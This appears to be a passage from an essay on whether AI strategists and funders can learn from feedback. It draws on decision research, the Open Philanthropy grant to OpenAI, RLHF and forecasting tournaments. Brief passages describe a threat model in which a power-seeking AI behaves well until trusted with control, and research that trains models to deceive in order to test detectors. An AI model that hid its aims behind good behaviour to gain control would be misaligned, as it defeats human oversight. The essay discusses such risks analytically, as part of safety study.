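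Gruetzemacher (2018), in *Rethinking AI Strategy and Policy as Entangled Super Wicked Problems*, applied this idea to AI. He borrowed the term "super wicked" from work on climate policy, where it describes wicked problems with four further features: time is running out, no central authority exists, the people trying to end the problem are also causing it, and decision makers discount the future too steeply. He classed algorithmic accountability and the automation of healthcare as ordinary wicked problems, and mass job loss and the militarisation of AI as super wicked. He put strategy for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can improve itself and transform society, in a third class, which he thought harder still because it is entangled with all the others. He also thought AI was worse than climate change in one respect, because everyone gains from cooperating on the climate, while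 some parties may do better by refusing to cooperate on AI.

His classification fits the dispute over Amodei's wait fairly well. Amodei, Lifland and Häggström disagree about what the problem is, and so about whether a delay of a few months is a solution or a distraction. But working on a wicked problem doesn't always produce wicked experience. Tax reform is a wicked problem, yet an official in a finance ministry can get good at predicting how much revenue a rate change will raise, because the figures come in every year. Conversely, a well-defined problem, such as diagnosing typhoid, can produce wicked experience. The two ideas overlap where Rittel and Webber say that planners have no immediate test and no second attempt, since such planners lack feedback in the way Hogarth described. The rest of their list is mostly about conflicts over values and definitions, which even perfect feedback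 wouldn't settle.

### How a funder with no discernment becomes confident

Well before he coined "wicked", Hogarth worked with Hillel Einhorn on why people remain confident in judgment that has little or no validity. The review article *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Einhorn and Hogarth, 1981) summarises the formal model they had published in 1978. The model applies to anyone who judges cases, acts on the favourable judgments, and then looks at the outcomes. Such a person typically never sees how the cases judged unfavourably would have turned out, because nobody acted on them. For example, an employer can't observe how the rejected applicants would have done the job.

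Suppose that a funder receives 100 proposals for work on AI policy and accepts 20. She has no discernment at all and might as well be drawing names from a hat. Half of all the proposals would succeed without her money, and funding raises the chance of success to 80%. On average, the outcomes are these:

| | With funding | Without funding |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 she accepts | 16 succeed | 10 would have succeeded |
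| The 80 she rejects | 64 would have succeeded | 40 succeed |

The funder sees 16 successes in 20 and concludes that she can pick winners. To check, she would have to compare that rate with the 64 in 80 directly below it, which is also 80%. But nobody will ever observe those 64 successes, because she did not fund the proposals.

Checking the rejected proposals misleads her further. If she looks them up, she finds that 40 of the 80 succeeded anyway, a rate of 50%, compared with 80% for the proposals she funded. Her money accounts for the whole gap, but to her it looks like strong evidence of good judgment. The money produced about six successes that wouldn't otherwise have happened, and it would have done the same for any other 20 proposals.

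Forecasting her own results would not show whether she chose proposals well either. If she had given every grant an 80% chance of success, her Brier score would average 0.16, better than the 0.25 she would get by always saying 50%. A longer career would not help, because more grants would only give her a more precise estimate of how often funded proposals succeed. The standard error of her success rate is about 9 percentage points after 20 grants and under 1 point after 2,000.

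Einhorn and Hogarth name three features of a task that can produce such flattering results. One is the treatment effect, of which the funder's money is an example. Another is the base rate. In a field where 80% of projects succeed whatever anyone does, a funder will see 16 successes in 20 even if her money has no effect. The third is the selection ratio, the share of cases that a judge accepts. Suppose a funder's ratings correlate only weakly with the quality of proposals, at 0.3, half the proposals are good enough to succeed, and money makes no difference. If ratings and quality both follow a bell curve, about 54% of her grants succeed when she accepts 80 proposals in 100, and about 67% when she accepts only the top 20, though her judgment is no better. Einhorn and Hogarth found that across a wide range of such conditions, people could learn to be overconfident in poor judgment and stay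 that way.

They add a psychological reason. People tend to remember outcomes as frequencies ("sixteen of my grants worked") rather than probabilities, because working out a probability also requires keeping track of the times when the event did not occur. People show the same neglect when they test a belief by looking for cases that would confirm it, and experimenters who tried to train them out of this habit mostly failed.

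A selection committee once got to see, by accident, how the applicants it had rejected would perform. *Belief in the unstructured interview* describes how a 1979 state law required the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to take 50 extra students late in the admissions process. The school had already rejected these applicants, largely because of impressions from interviews in which interviewers asked whatever they liked. By the end of medical school and one further year of training, the 50 did not differ meaningfully from the students the school had wanted in dropout rates, academic work, clinical work or honours. Both groups received the same training, so the comparison wasn't distorted by favoured students getting more help. Without the law, the interviewers could have kept citing the good doctors they had picked as evidence of their judgment, with no rejected applicants to compare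 them with.

Wellock says such accidents seldom happen in Olympic sport. Selected athletes get coaching, funding and places in competitions, which make them better, while those left out lose the means of proving the selectors wrong. An accountant misjudged by one firm can apply to another, but a single national body often controls the only route to the Olympics. Wellock offers this as a hypothesis about senior athletes and has not measured it directly. If it is right, the number of independent selectors matters a great deal. In a research field with many funders, a project wrongly rejected by one may succeed with money from another and so correct the first funder's opinion. In a field with one or two large funders, the mistake is likely to stay hidden.

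Knowing about this problem doesn't necessarily fix it. Einhorn and Hogarth imagine a waiter in a busy restaurant who thinks he can tell which customers will tip well. He gives those customers better service and they do tip well, perhaps only because of the service. He could find out by serving some of the promising customers badly and some of the unpromising ones well, but if his judgment is good, the experiment will cost him tips. The funder could likewise award some of her grants by lottery. This would lower her expected number of successes only if she is good at picking grants, so the more she trusts her judgment, the more successes she will expect to lose by running the test.

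Psychologists have separate names for several other ways in which part of the evidence goes missing, and the two-settings framework accommodates them:

- *Survivorship bias.* Failures drop out of view. Mutual fund companies close their worst funds, so the past returns of the remaining ones look better than investors' real experience was. Failed entrepreneurs likewise disappear, and people who study those still in business overestimate the odds.
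- *Censorship bias.* Observations stop at some limit. A manager notices when an employee falls short of the assigned work but not how much more a successful employee could have done.
- *The hot stove effect.* People avoid whatever has hurt them once. A manager who drops a new process after a bad first week never finds out whether the second month would have been better.

The hot stove effect pushes people towards pessimism. People eventually correct an overly good first impression of an option because they keep trying it, but after an overly bad one they stop trying and never learn that they were wrong. A funder whose first lobbying grant ended in public embarrassment may avoid lobbying for the next decade, and may believe that experience taught them to.

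### Undue humility and ill-structured domains

*The Experience Heuristic*, Grüning and Krueger's (2021) review of a popular book by Soyer and Hogarth, criticises this literature as incomplete. Experience can be valid or invalid, and people can have high or low confidence in it. Of these four combinations, the book concentrates on high confidence in invalid experience. Grüning and Krueger want equal attention for people who learned in a kind environment and don't realise it, such as someone who returns to a skill after a long break and underestimates how well they will do. They also point to people who know that their environment is wicked and discount their experience. They call the claim that experience always teaches well a straw man, and they observe that books about flaws in human thinking sell.

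This criticism of the book seems fair, but it has less force against the underlying theory, because a funder can also end up underconfident for the same reason. Suppose that only 5% of proposals in a field succeed, that funding doesn't change the odds, and that 15% of one funder's picks succeed. In 20 grants she sees 3 successes and 17 failures. She again can't see how often other proposals succeed, so she may well decide that she has no talent for picking them, even though her picks succeed three times as often as proposals chosen at random. Missing evidence therefore makes confidence uninformative in general, and the base rate largely determines whether people are too confident or too doubtful. AI strategy may contain both kinds of people, since some projects nearly always meet their own definition of success, such as publishing a report, while others, such as passing a federal law, nearly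 always fail.

Grüning and Krueger also propose that expertise means both performing better than most people and judging accurately how good one's judgments are. On this view, the best adviser in a wicked environment knows the limits of their experience and still does discernibly better than a non-expert. This ideal is sensible, but a policy maker can't recognise such an adviser by their modesty, because people who know very little can sound modest too.

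Commoncog, a publication about business expertise, raises the more hopeful objection that a domain's structure is independent of the quality of its feedback, so experience in an ill-structured domain need not be misleading. Researchers call a domain ill-structured if its concepts take very different forms from one case to the next, as "heart attack" does in medicine and "competitive advantage" does in business. Quadratic equations, by contrast, can all be solved by the same method. Medicine has valid cues, but emergency physicians still learn in a wicked environment. Investors work in a very ill-structured domain, but they can make their own learning kinder by writing down each decision and its reasons, then reviewing the entry once the result is known. Hogarth and colleagues also favour building kind environments on purpose, for instance with simulated experience.

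Commoncog is right that the two properties are independent, so nobody can dismiss a strategist's experience merely because AI policy is messy. But a decision journal can fix only some kinds of wickedness. It helps when feedback arrives late, or when the person would otherwise misremember what they had expected. It doesn't help when the person's own action produced the outcome, or with cases nobody tried. The funder could keep a perfect journal for 20 years and would still find that about 80% of her grants had succeeded.

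Lack of structure also makes a mismatch harder to detect. The personnel manager could compare this year's applicants with last year's because both groups took the same test. A strategist who has studied 30 laws that slowed down an industry must first decide whether a 60-day wait for AI companies is another case of the same kind, and the 30 laws may have too little in common to answer that.

Commoncog reproduces Hogarth's list of questions for readers to ask about their own intuitions. How often have you made this kind of judgment? Was the feedback clear and prompt? Could a self-fulfilling prophecy have compromised it? The typhoid physician would have answered the first two without hesitation, but the third would have helped him only if he already suspected that his hands were spreading the disease.

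## What feedback AI strategists receive

Nobody could answer Hogarth's questions for AI strategy as a whole, because a strategist makes several kinds of judgment and gets feedback on some much sooner than on others. For example, an adviser who urges Congress to adopt Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days has to judge what the next AI models will be able to do, whether the bill can pass, whether the campaign groups she recommends to funders will do the work they promise, how companies will behave under the law, and whether any of this makes a catastrophe less likely. She will find out within months whether she was right about the next models, but she may never find out whether she was right about the risk of catastrophe.

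### Five judgments in one recommendation

The timings below are rough, but the gaps between the rows are wide.

| Judgment | How soon results arrive | How often | How clear they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI models will be able to do within a year | Weeks to months | Many times a year | Clear, if someone fixed the test in advance |
| Whether a bill becomes law | Months to a few years | A few times a year | Clear on whether it passed, unclear on whose efforts mattered |
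| Whether a grantee delivers | One to three years | Dozens of times for a large funder, seldom for a small one | Clear for a promised report or tool, less so for its quality |
| How companies respond to a law, pledge or campaign | Months to years | Rarely, since few companies lead the field | Mixed: outsiders see what companies publish but little of what they decide in private |
| Whether an action lowered the risk of catastrophe | Possibly never | At most once, if the catastrophe is final | Very unclear |

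The feedback in the last row is so poor partly because an uneventful year fits almost any view of the risk. Suppose the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe was 2% before a new law, and strategists disagree about whether the law halved it or did nothing. A year without a catastrophe has a 99% chance if the law worked and a 98% chance if it didn't, so it favours the view that the law worked by a factor of only 1.01. After ten such years the factor is about 1.11, which would move someone who began undecided from 50% to just under 53% confidence that the law worked. Reaching 75% would take more than a century without a catastrophe.

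If Kahneman and Klein are right about how skill develops, a person could become expert at forecasting AI capabilities, and perhaps at counting votes in Congress, while remaining no better than a newcomer at judging what lowers catastrophic risk. Expertise in AI strategy is therefore likely to be fractionated. It would be hard to notice where a person's expertise ends, because all five judgments go into one recommendation.

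Holden Karnofsky co-founded the charitable funder Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he declined to say whether Anthropic should campaign harder for strong regulation, because its policy team knew Washington and he didn't. That was sensible, but the team's experience presumably helps most in judging what can pass. Working in Washington gives much less feedback on the separate question of what Anthropic ought to want.

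Careful reasoning can make up for some of the missing feedback on the judgment in the last row. Someone who is badly wrong about capabilities will probably be wrong about the risk too, so skill in the upper rows removes some errors. But nobody has tested a rule for how much safer each month of delay makes the world, whereas astronomers predict eclipses by combining facts using tested laws.

### How experience misleads

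When results do arrive, they may mislead, because all of the mismatches that Hogarth and his colleagues described have counterparts in AI strategy.

Strategists never see the results of options that nobody took. Karnofsky recalls a short period when people in AI safety were extremely keen on requiring AI companies to get licences. Anthropic did not endorse the idea, and he thinks that if it had, there would still have been no licensing regime and the company would have lost a great deal of credibility. He may be right, but nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had endorsed licensing.

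AI systems also change between the time a strategist learns a lesson and the time they apply it. Paul Christiano led early work at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to earn better ratings. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano recalls trying the idea on language models in mid-2017 with a colleague, Alec Radford. The prototype did not look promising enough to scale up. It used a kind of neural network that predated the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. A manager who concluded from that prototype that human feedback was no use for language models would have learned something true of the older networks, but transformers were about to replace them.

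Warnings can alter what they predict. Rob Wiblin, interviewing Karnofsky, said that by July 2025 the newest models seemed able to give amateurs some help towards creating a pandemic, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had tried to put safeguards in place. If no attack follows, the people who gave the warning can credit the safeguards, and sceptics can reply that there was never much danger. A warning can also hasten what it warns against. Karnofsky says that some of the people now making AI more capable are in the field because they are concerned about safety, and that progress would slow slightly if everyone with that concern left. A strategist who persuaded such people to enter the field by telling them that powerful AI was coming therefore helped slightly to make her forecast come true.

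The mismatch is worst for catastrophe, because strategists learn from AI systems too weak to seize control and want to apply the lessons to systems that might be strong enough. Karnofsky thinks an AI seeking power might do best by behaving perfectly until people had put it in charge of almost everything. People would then see the same good behavior for years from a dangerous system as from a harmless one. They would come to trust both, and if that trust proved fatal, they could not try again.

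Christiano is more hopeful about learning early. He wants researchers to deliberately create small, contained versions of such failures, and he considers it an open empirical question whether deception would emerge despite simple countermeasures. Experiments like these make the learning setting more like the target setting, though researchers can create only the failures they have thought of.

### Approval comes first

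While strategists wait for results, they get feedback from one another. Readers of LessWrong, a forum where many people in AI safety publish, can vote on a post within minutes. The site also holds a yearly review meant to judge lasting value better than those votes do. According to a notice displayed with the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, accurate prediction markets on the review could improve writers' incentives. The question in the notice, whether the essay will make the review's top fifty, can be resolved, but somebody could earn an excellent Brier score on a hundred questions like it just by knowing what LessWrong readers admire.

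A rise in an AI company's value also rewards everyone who shaped its strategy, whether or not the strategy has made AI safer, and the money comes before the results are known. Karnofsky's wife co-founded Anthropic, and Wiblin put the family's stake at tens of millions of dollars, possibly hundreds. Karnofsky called the worry about bias completely legitimate and said that people shouldn't trust him in general. He added that ideology and personal history distort judgment too.

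Friendship and employment may have similar effects. A critic of Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* wrote that affiliation with OpenAI had in the past led safety researchers, including Christiano and the critic, to behave in low-integrity ways. This is one person's opinion of a group of colleagues, but the critic claims to have felt the pressure too.

Peer approval carries some information. A good critic can find a false assumption years before events expose it, and there may be no better feedback for the last row of the table. But peers who learned from the same few episodes are likely to share the same mistakes, and their praise feels much like success.

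### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit devoted mostly to technical research. It expected the money to do some good, but its main reason for the grant was a partnership with OpenAI (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to press for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend.

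Open Philanthropy argued roughly that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to be extraordinarily important. It thought nobody could plan well for events ten or more years away, so being close to those events was worth more than any particular line of research. It also expected that working inside a leading laboratory would teach it about the field and give safety research more standing among AI scientists. It added that it was generally willing to spend a lot for a relatively small chance of a very large effect.

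It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Some of the people best placed to tell Karnofsky how the partnership was going were therefore his friends and future family, though this doesn't show that the reasoning was bad.

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. That September, OpenAI (2021) announced that it had appointed Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, to the board. In November 2023, Toner and other directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. When she resigned, Toner (2023) wrote that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company and that the directors had not wanted to slow its work.

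More came out in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Natasha McCauley, another director who had voted for the dismissal, testified that the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what Altman told it (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, said that the new directors had less safety experience than those they replaced, and that OpenAI later broke up two safety teams, including hers. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Ilya Sutskever had considered his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year before he and the others acted. OpenAI argued that Musk was mainly trying to damage a competitor of his own AI company. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported, but this did not settle whether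 the board seat had made anyone safer.

Karnofsky gave the best case for the grant in *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, a Dwarkesh Podcast episode from January 2023, ten months before the dismissal. He accepted that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare, but he thought that OpenAI had set some important precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whichever company would have taken its place. The grant had also given his organisation a part in OpenAI's early decisions. The board on which the grant bought a seat later tried to use its power by dismissing Altman, who was out for several days. If he had stayed out, admirers might now describe the grant as one of the shrewdest in philanthropy.

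Critics began arguing almost immediately that the grant was harmful. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that OpenAI mainly gained an endorsement, because a leading funder of AI safety had aligned itself socially with the company. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Critics now add that the endorsement drew safety-minded people into building more powerful AI, and that OpenAI's directors tried and failed to replace the chief executive. They also suspect that the $30 million sped up OpenAI's research. Defenders answer that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, perhaps by turning to commercial investors sooner.

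Open Philanthropy was right in 2017 that OpenAI would matter enormously, and KTVU reports the company's value as $852 billion. The hope of lasting influence through the board looks much weaker after November 2023. Whether the partnership lowered the risk from AI is no clearer than it was in 2017. One question Open Philanthropy set for its own reviews was whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did. Answering it would require knowing what OpenAI would have done without Karnofsky, and, as with any past decision, the alternative was not observed.

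Even a plain failure would reveal little about the judgment of the people who chose the grant, because they had presented it as a long shot. Karnofsky told the Dwarkesh Podcast that his job was to find ten things to try and have nine fail embarrassingly. Suppose that wise bets of this kind fail 90% of the time and foolish ones fail 98% of the time. An observer who was 50% confident that a bet was wise should still be about 48% confident after seeing it fail.

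By 2025 Karnofsky had become less positive about unusual governance structures for AI companies, having seen that they could go wrong in unexpected ways and cause a backlash. He said he had been keen on them partly because so little else in the field looked solid, and he still thinks they are worth trying. The lesson he drew seems reasonable, but it is based on a handful of companies and one dismissal that might have ended differently.

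### Human feedback as safety research

In the version of RLHF that OpenAI came to use, people compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer. They then use those predictions as the reward when training the first model. Christiano worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020, at first under Dario Amodei. He argues that the simplest plausible way to align an AI is to have people judge its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and to train it to act in ways they rate highly.

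He expected simple versions to have problems, since consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it was too late to correct it. But most of the researchers he talked to weren't interested in these deeper difficulties, because they thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical for more mundane reasons. He hoped a working version would get people to study the difficulties and look for fixes.

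The first project to use the method was surprisingly successful. The version for language models followed in 2019 and took about 2.5 times as long as Christiano had planned. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with human feedback. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

Christiano still stands behind the work. He says researchers learn more about how human feedback will fail by building it and watching than by arguing about it. Several more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same technical parts. He also thinks most effective safety work will be done on systems close to being dangerous, which limits the value of delaying them. Opponents say human feedback hides bad behaviour and gives developers a false sense of security. He answers that researchers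 can still train models without it to study the problem, and that developers would otherwise have hidden the same faults with cruder tricks.

The more serious charge against Christiano is that he helped start a race. A critic commenting on the essay argued that ChatGPT had set Google and Microsoft against each other and was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, mostly attributable to human feedback. Christiano found the figure unreasonable until it became clear that they had different totals in mind. The critic put all AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion 2% to 5% of the total, and Christiano said he would probably agree with that.

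He guessed that holding back ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, and that his own work from 2017 to 2020 had brought it forward by perhaps a few days. The critic thought the extra money would speed up advanced AI three to five times as much per dollar as other AI investment, and that there was some chance ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race.

They also disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's success came from human feedback, as opposed to a convenient, free chat window and a better underlying model. The ideal evidence would be a second ChatGPT, released in the same month without human feedback. People made do with worse comparisons:

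- OpenAI had offered a model trained on examples of good answers and then a successor trained with human feedback. Christiano had seen tests suggesting a real but modest improvement. But OpenAI may have changed the underlying training data as well.
- Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, appeared in early 2023, and the critic judged it too badly behaved to be a viable product. He took it as a sign of what companies would have had without human feedback, relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

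Another commenter argued that if other people would have developed the method anyway, as Christiano believes, his work did little harm but also little good, and that if they wouldn't have, he is responsible for the speed-up. Christiano replied that doing something sooner or differently still matters, and that one has to compare the sizes of the good and bad effects. His logic is right, but the two sides estimated only the harm, and most of their estimates put the speed-up at days or weeks. Without an estimate of the benefit, a reader who accepts every figure in the exchange still can't tell whether the work was worthwhile.

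One critic recalled Christiano saying, before ChatGPT, that human feedback was unlikely to have as large a commercial effect as it later did, but admitted that he might be misremembering. A dated forecast would at least have shown what Christiano predicted.

Despite the dispute, the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI's business, appointed Christiano to its board and safety committee in September 2026. It listed his foundational work on human feedback among his qualifications. That work shows that he can judge which research will succeed technically. Whether it also shows good strategic judgment depends on the question that he and his critics couldn't resolve.

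### Where feedback has improved

Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that safety work used to consist mostly of theorising and persuasion, with little sign of whether either was working. He now lists 39 concrete projects. In one kind, researchers train an AI to deceive and then check whether a detection method catches it. They know the right answer because they created the deception themselves. A funder of such work can find out within months whether the grantee delivered, which was seldom possible with a grant for thinking about the alignment problem.

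Public events are also providing more feedback, though each tests only some of the judgments in the table. For example, the signs in 2025 that AI models could help amateurs with pandemic pathogens tested forecasts of near-term capabilities. Anyone who had predicted that such help was a decade away could see the mistake. The signs are a much poorer test of estimates of the danger, because they don't show how many people would try to misuse the help.

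OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 gave strategists feedback on how companies respond to outside pressure. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan for a year. OpenAI made commitments in connection with their reviews and completed the restructuring, with the non-profit keeping formal control. Strategists who had expected state officials to block the change, or to have no effect on it, were wrong. It will take longer to learn whether OpenAI keeps its commitments when they become burdensome. The first laws on frontier AI, passed in 2025 and 2026, have likewise already settled some forecasts about what legislators will accept, but evidence about how companies comply is only beginning to accumulate.

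Strategists may respond to this by moving towards work with measurable results. That would make their track records better and easier to assess, but it wouldn't necessarily improve their choices. Wiblin suggested that for some technical projects one could now be about 60% confident of doing more good than harm, looking 20 to 50 years ahead. Karnofsky, though enthusiastic about measurable work, put the chance of a good effect on the long-run future barely above 50%. He imagined an alignment method that excites people so much that they drop a different approach, and then fails where the other approach would have worked. Until that failure, the researchers who developed the method might have seen only encouraging results.

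## How much a forecasting record says about skill

Forecasting tournaments give participants the prompt, unambiguous results that AI strategists mostly lack. If any forecasting record can separate skill from luck, a tournament record should.

### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a forecasting tournament for five research teams and a control group. Participants estimated probabilities for hundreds of questions, mostly about world politics, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The questions generally concerned events more than a month but less than a year away. The organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, so that nobody could score well just by forecasting near-certainties. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, was led by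 Tetlock and Barbara Mellers and recruited thousands of volunteers online. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports that the team beat the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second.

The project chose its superforecasters solely by their rank at the end of a season, which lasted about nine months and included more than 100 questions. It invited the top 2% to join elite teams for the next season. If scores depended only on luck, about 2% of those people would have reached the top 2% again. Kokotajlo puts the actual figure at roughly 70% and the correlation between all forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next at 0.65, so skill at this kind of forecasting clearly exists and lasts.

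The 70% figure probably overstates the superforecasters' skill, though. If scores follow a bell curve with a correlation of 0.65, only about 27% of the top 2% would return to the top 2%. The elite teams are the most likely reason for the gap, since forecasters in teams were on average 23% more accurate than those working alone. Like the personnel manager whose promising recruits all got mentors, the project helped the people it had picked to perform better, so their later results partly reflect that help.

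Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, avoid this problem by analysing 515 of the project's volunteers who worked alone. They split each person's questions at random into two halves, averaging a little over 20 questions each, and found a correlation of 0.74 between accuracy on one half and on the other. They put the correlation between ranks in successive seasons at only about 0.45. Accuracy within a season evidently reflects some things that don't last, such as how much free time a person has. Kokotajlo points out that the volunteers were unpaid, and that some presumably had a child or changed jobs and stopped reading the news for a month, so their ability may be steadier than their scores. But a policy maker wants to know how well an adviser will judge next year, and distractions can affect that too.

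With a correlation of 0.45, forecasters who get extreme scores in one season will tend to score nearer the average in the next, because their extreme scores were partly luck. This is called regression to the mean. On average, a forecaster who finished two standard deviations better than the field will finish 0.9 standard deviations better the following season (2 × 0.45). Results in shorter contests depend even more on luck. The Metaculus Cup has about fifty questions a season, and according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, only two of the humans who finished in the top ten in spring 2026 were there again partway through the summer.

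If two seasons measure the same lasting skill equally well, one season's record correlates with that skill at the square root of their 0.45 correlation, or about 0.67. A policy maker who compared two forecasters drawn at random from such a pool and chose the one with the better record would pick the more skilled one about 73% of the time. That figure doesn't account for whether the skill has much to do with AI strategy.

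### Which measures predict accuracy

Few people in AI strategy have answered 100 scored questions, so other indicators of forecasting skill would be useful. Atanasov and Himmelstein catalogued more than 40 possible indicators and tested many of them on the 515 volunteers. These are some of the correlations with accuracy, with signs arranged so that a positive number means better forecasts. Where an indicator is calculated from a person's forecasts, accuracy is measured on a separate set of questions.

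| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Past accuracy | 0.74 |
| Closeness of forecasts to the crowd's | 0.60 |
| Changing forecasts in small steps | 0.45 |
| Changing forecasts often | 0.32 |
| Tests of reasoning and numeracy | 0.27 |
| Tests of political knowledge | 0.10 |
| Holding an advanced degree | about 0 |
| Rating oneself an expert on the question | 0.00 |

Past accuracy predicts a forecaster's future accuracy far better than anything people normally put on a CV. In Tetlock's earlier research, the experts whom journalists and governments consulted most were also more overconfident. A policy maker who chooses forecasters by credentials and reputation instead of track record is therefore likely to get worse forecasts.

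The advantage of foxes over hedgehogs, prominent in Tetlock's 2005 book, did not recur among volunteers. Those who described themselves as foxes were barely more accurate than the rest, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The trait may matter only among professional experts. Atanasov and Himmelstein also suspect that people learn which answers make them look good once a questionnaire becomes well known. They advise watching what forecasters do and paying little attention to how they describe themselves.

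Closeness to the crowd is a useful measure of skill because it is available before any question resolves. It works because the average of many forecasts is usually more accurate than most individual forecasters. But someone who merely copied the consensus would also score well, and Atanasov and Himmelstein concede that the measure may miss accurate forecasters with unusual views. This limits its use for judging AI strategists, since people often want them for their unusual views.

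### How many questions it takes

A Brier score means little without information about the questions. As Astral Codex Ten remarks, even a perfect hit rate is unimpressive if the questions are like whether the sun will rise tomorrow. If an event has a true probability q, the expected score includes a term, q(1 − q), that no amount of skill can reduce. A forecaster who knows the exact chances will average 0.24 on questions where the favourite has a 60% chance. A less accurate forecaster who says 85% when the true chance is 95% will average a better (lower) score, under 0.06.

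Most questions also get easier as the deadline approaches, so a fair comparison requires forecasters to answer the same questions at the same time. The Good Judgment Project approximated this by scoring forecasts for every day a question was open and giving anyone who arrived late or skipped a question the median score of their peers.

Even on identical questions, luck can decide who comes out ahead. Let two forecasters answer the same n questions, and take the difference between their Brier scores on each one. Call the true average difference δ and the standard deviation of the differences σ. If the questions are independent, the observed average has a standard error of σ/√n. By the usual convention a gap is significant if it is more than z = 1.96 standard errors from zero, which would happen by luck only one time in 20 if the two were equally good. Setting δ = z·σ/√n and solving for n gives:

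n = (z·σ/δ)²

With σ at 0.2, a plausible figure for two people who often disagree:

- A true gap of 0.05 needs about 62 questions.
- A true gap of 0.02 needs about 384.

These gaps are larger than they look. A forecaster who trails a perfectly informed one by 0.05 misses the true chance by about 22 percentage points on every question, and one who trails by 0.02 misses it by about 14. Establishing that one adviser is that much worse than another can take nearly 400 questions.

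The formula also underestimates how many questions are needed to detect a gap reliably. With 62 questions, the observed gap will fall short of significance about half the time, since it is as likely to be below the true gap as above it. An 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 126 questions for the larger gap and 785 for the smaller.

According to Hatch in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the project, considers people for certification as superforecasters only after they have answered at least 100 questions. With σ at 0.2, a hundred independent questions can establish a gap of about 0.04. That is usually enough to tell an excellent forecaster from a poor one, but not to rank the excellent ones. Among 1,000 equally skilled forecasters, about 25 would beat the average by a statistically significant margin through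 luck, and people tend to hear only about the winners.

### Questions that stand or fall together

The calculation so far assumes that each question is a fresh test. If the score differences on any two questions have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is not σ²/n but (σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)ρ). So n such questions carry only as much information as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

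In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast dangers from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. If the correlation between questions were 0.2, those 38 would carry about as much information as 4.5 independent questions. Adding more of the same kind would hardly help, because the effective number of questions never exceeds 1/ρ, which here is 5. With five independent questions and σ at 0.2, the gap between two forecasters' scores would have to be about 0.18 or more to be significant, and few serious forecasters differ by that much.

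A correlation of 0.2 is probably too high for that tournament as a whole, since pandemics and benchmark scores have little to do with each other, but it could well be too low for a set of questions entirely about AI. Whether a model will pass an exam, how much a company will earn and how soon AI will write most of its code all depend on how fast AI is progressing, so people who misjudge the pace will tend to miss in the same direction on all three. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament missed in the same direction on all four AI benchmarks that Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared the forecasts of superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself with 18 months of events and found that nearly everyone except the company leaders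 had expected slower progress.

Someone who believed in 2022 that AI would advance faster than most people thought could therefore have outperformed other forecasters on dozens of questions by being right about one thing. They deserve credit for this, because an AI strategist needs to get the pace of progress right. But those dozens of successes amount to something close to a single correct answer, which an enthusiast who had looked at no evidence might also have given.

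### When a correct prediction is a bad sign

Reputations often rest on even less evidence, just one striking forecast that came true. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) argue that such a success can be a sign of poor judgment. They support this with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and economists' forecasts of interest rates and inflation from a Wall Street Journal survey. In an interview, *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) says that the analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts, six in all, had the worst record in the survey, missing by 41.5% on average, while the others missed by 17.4%.

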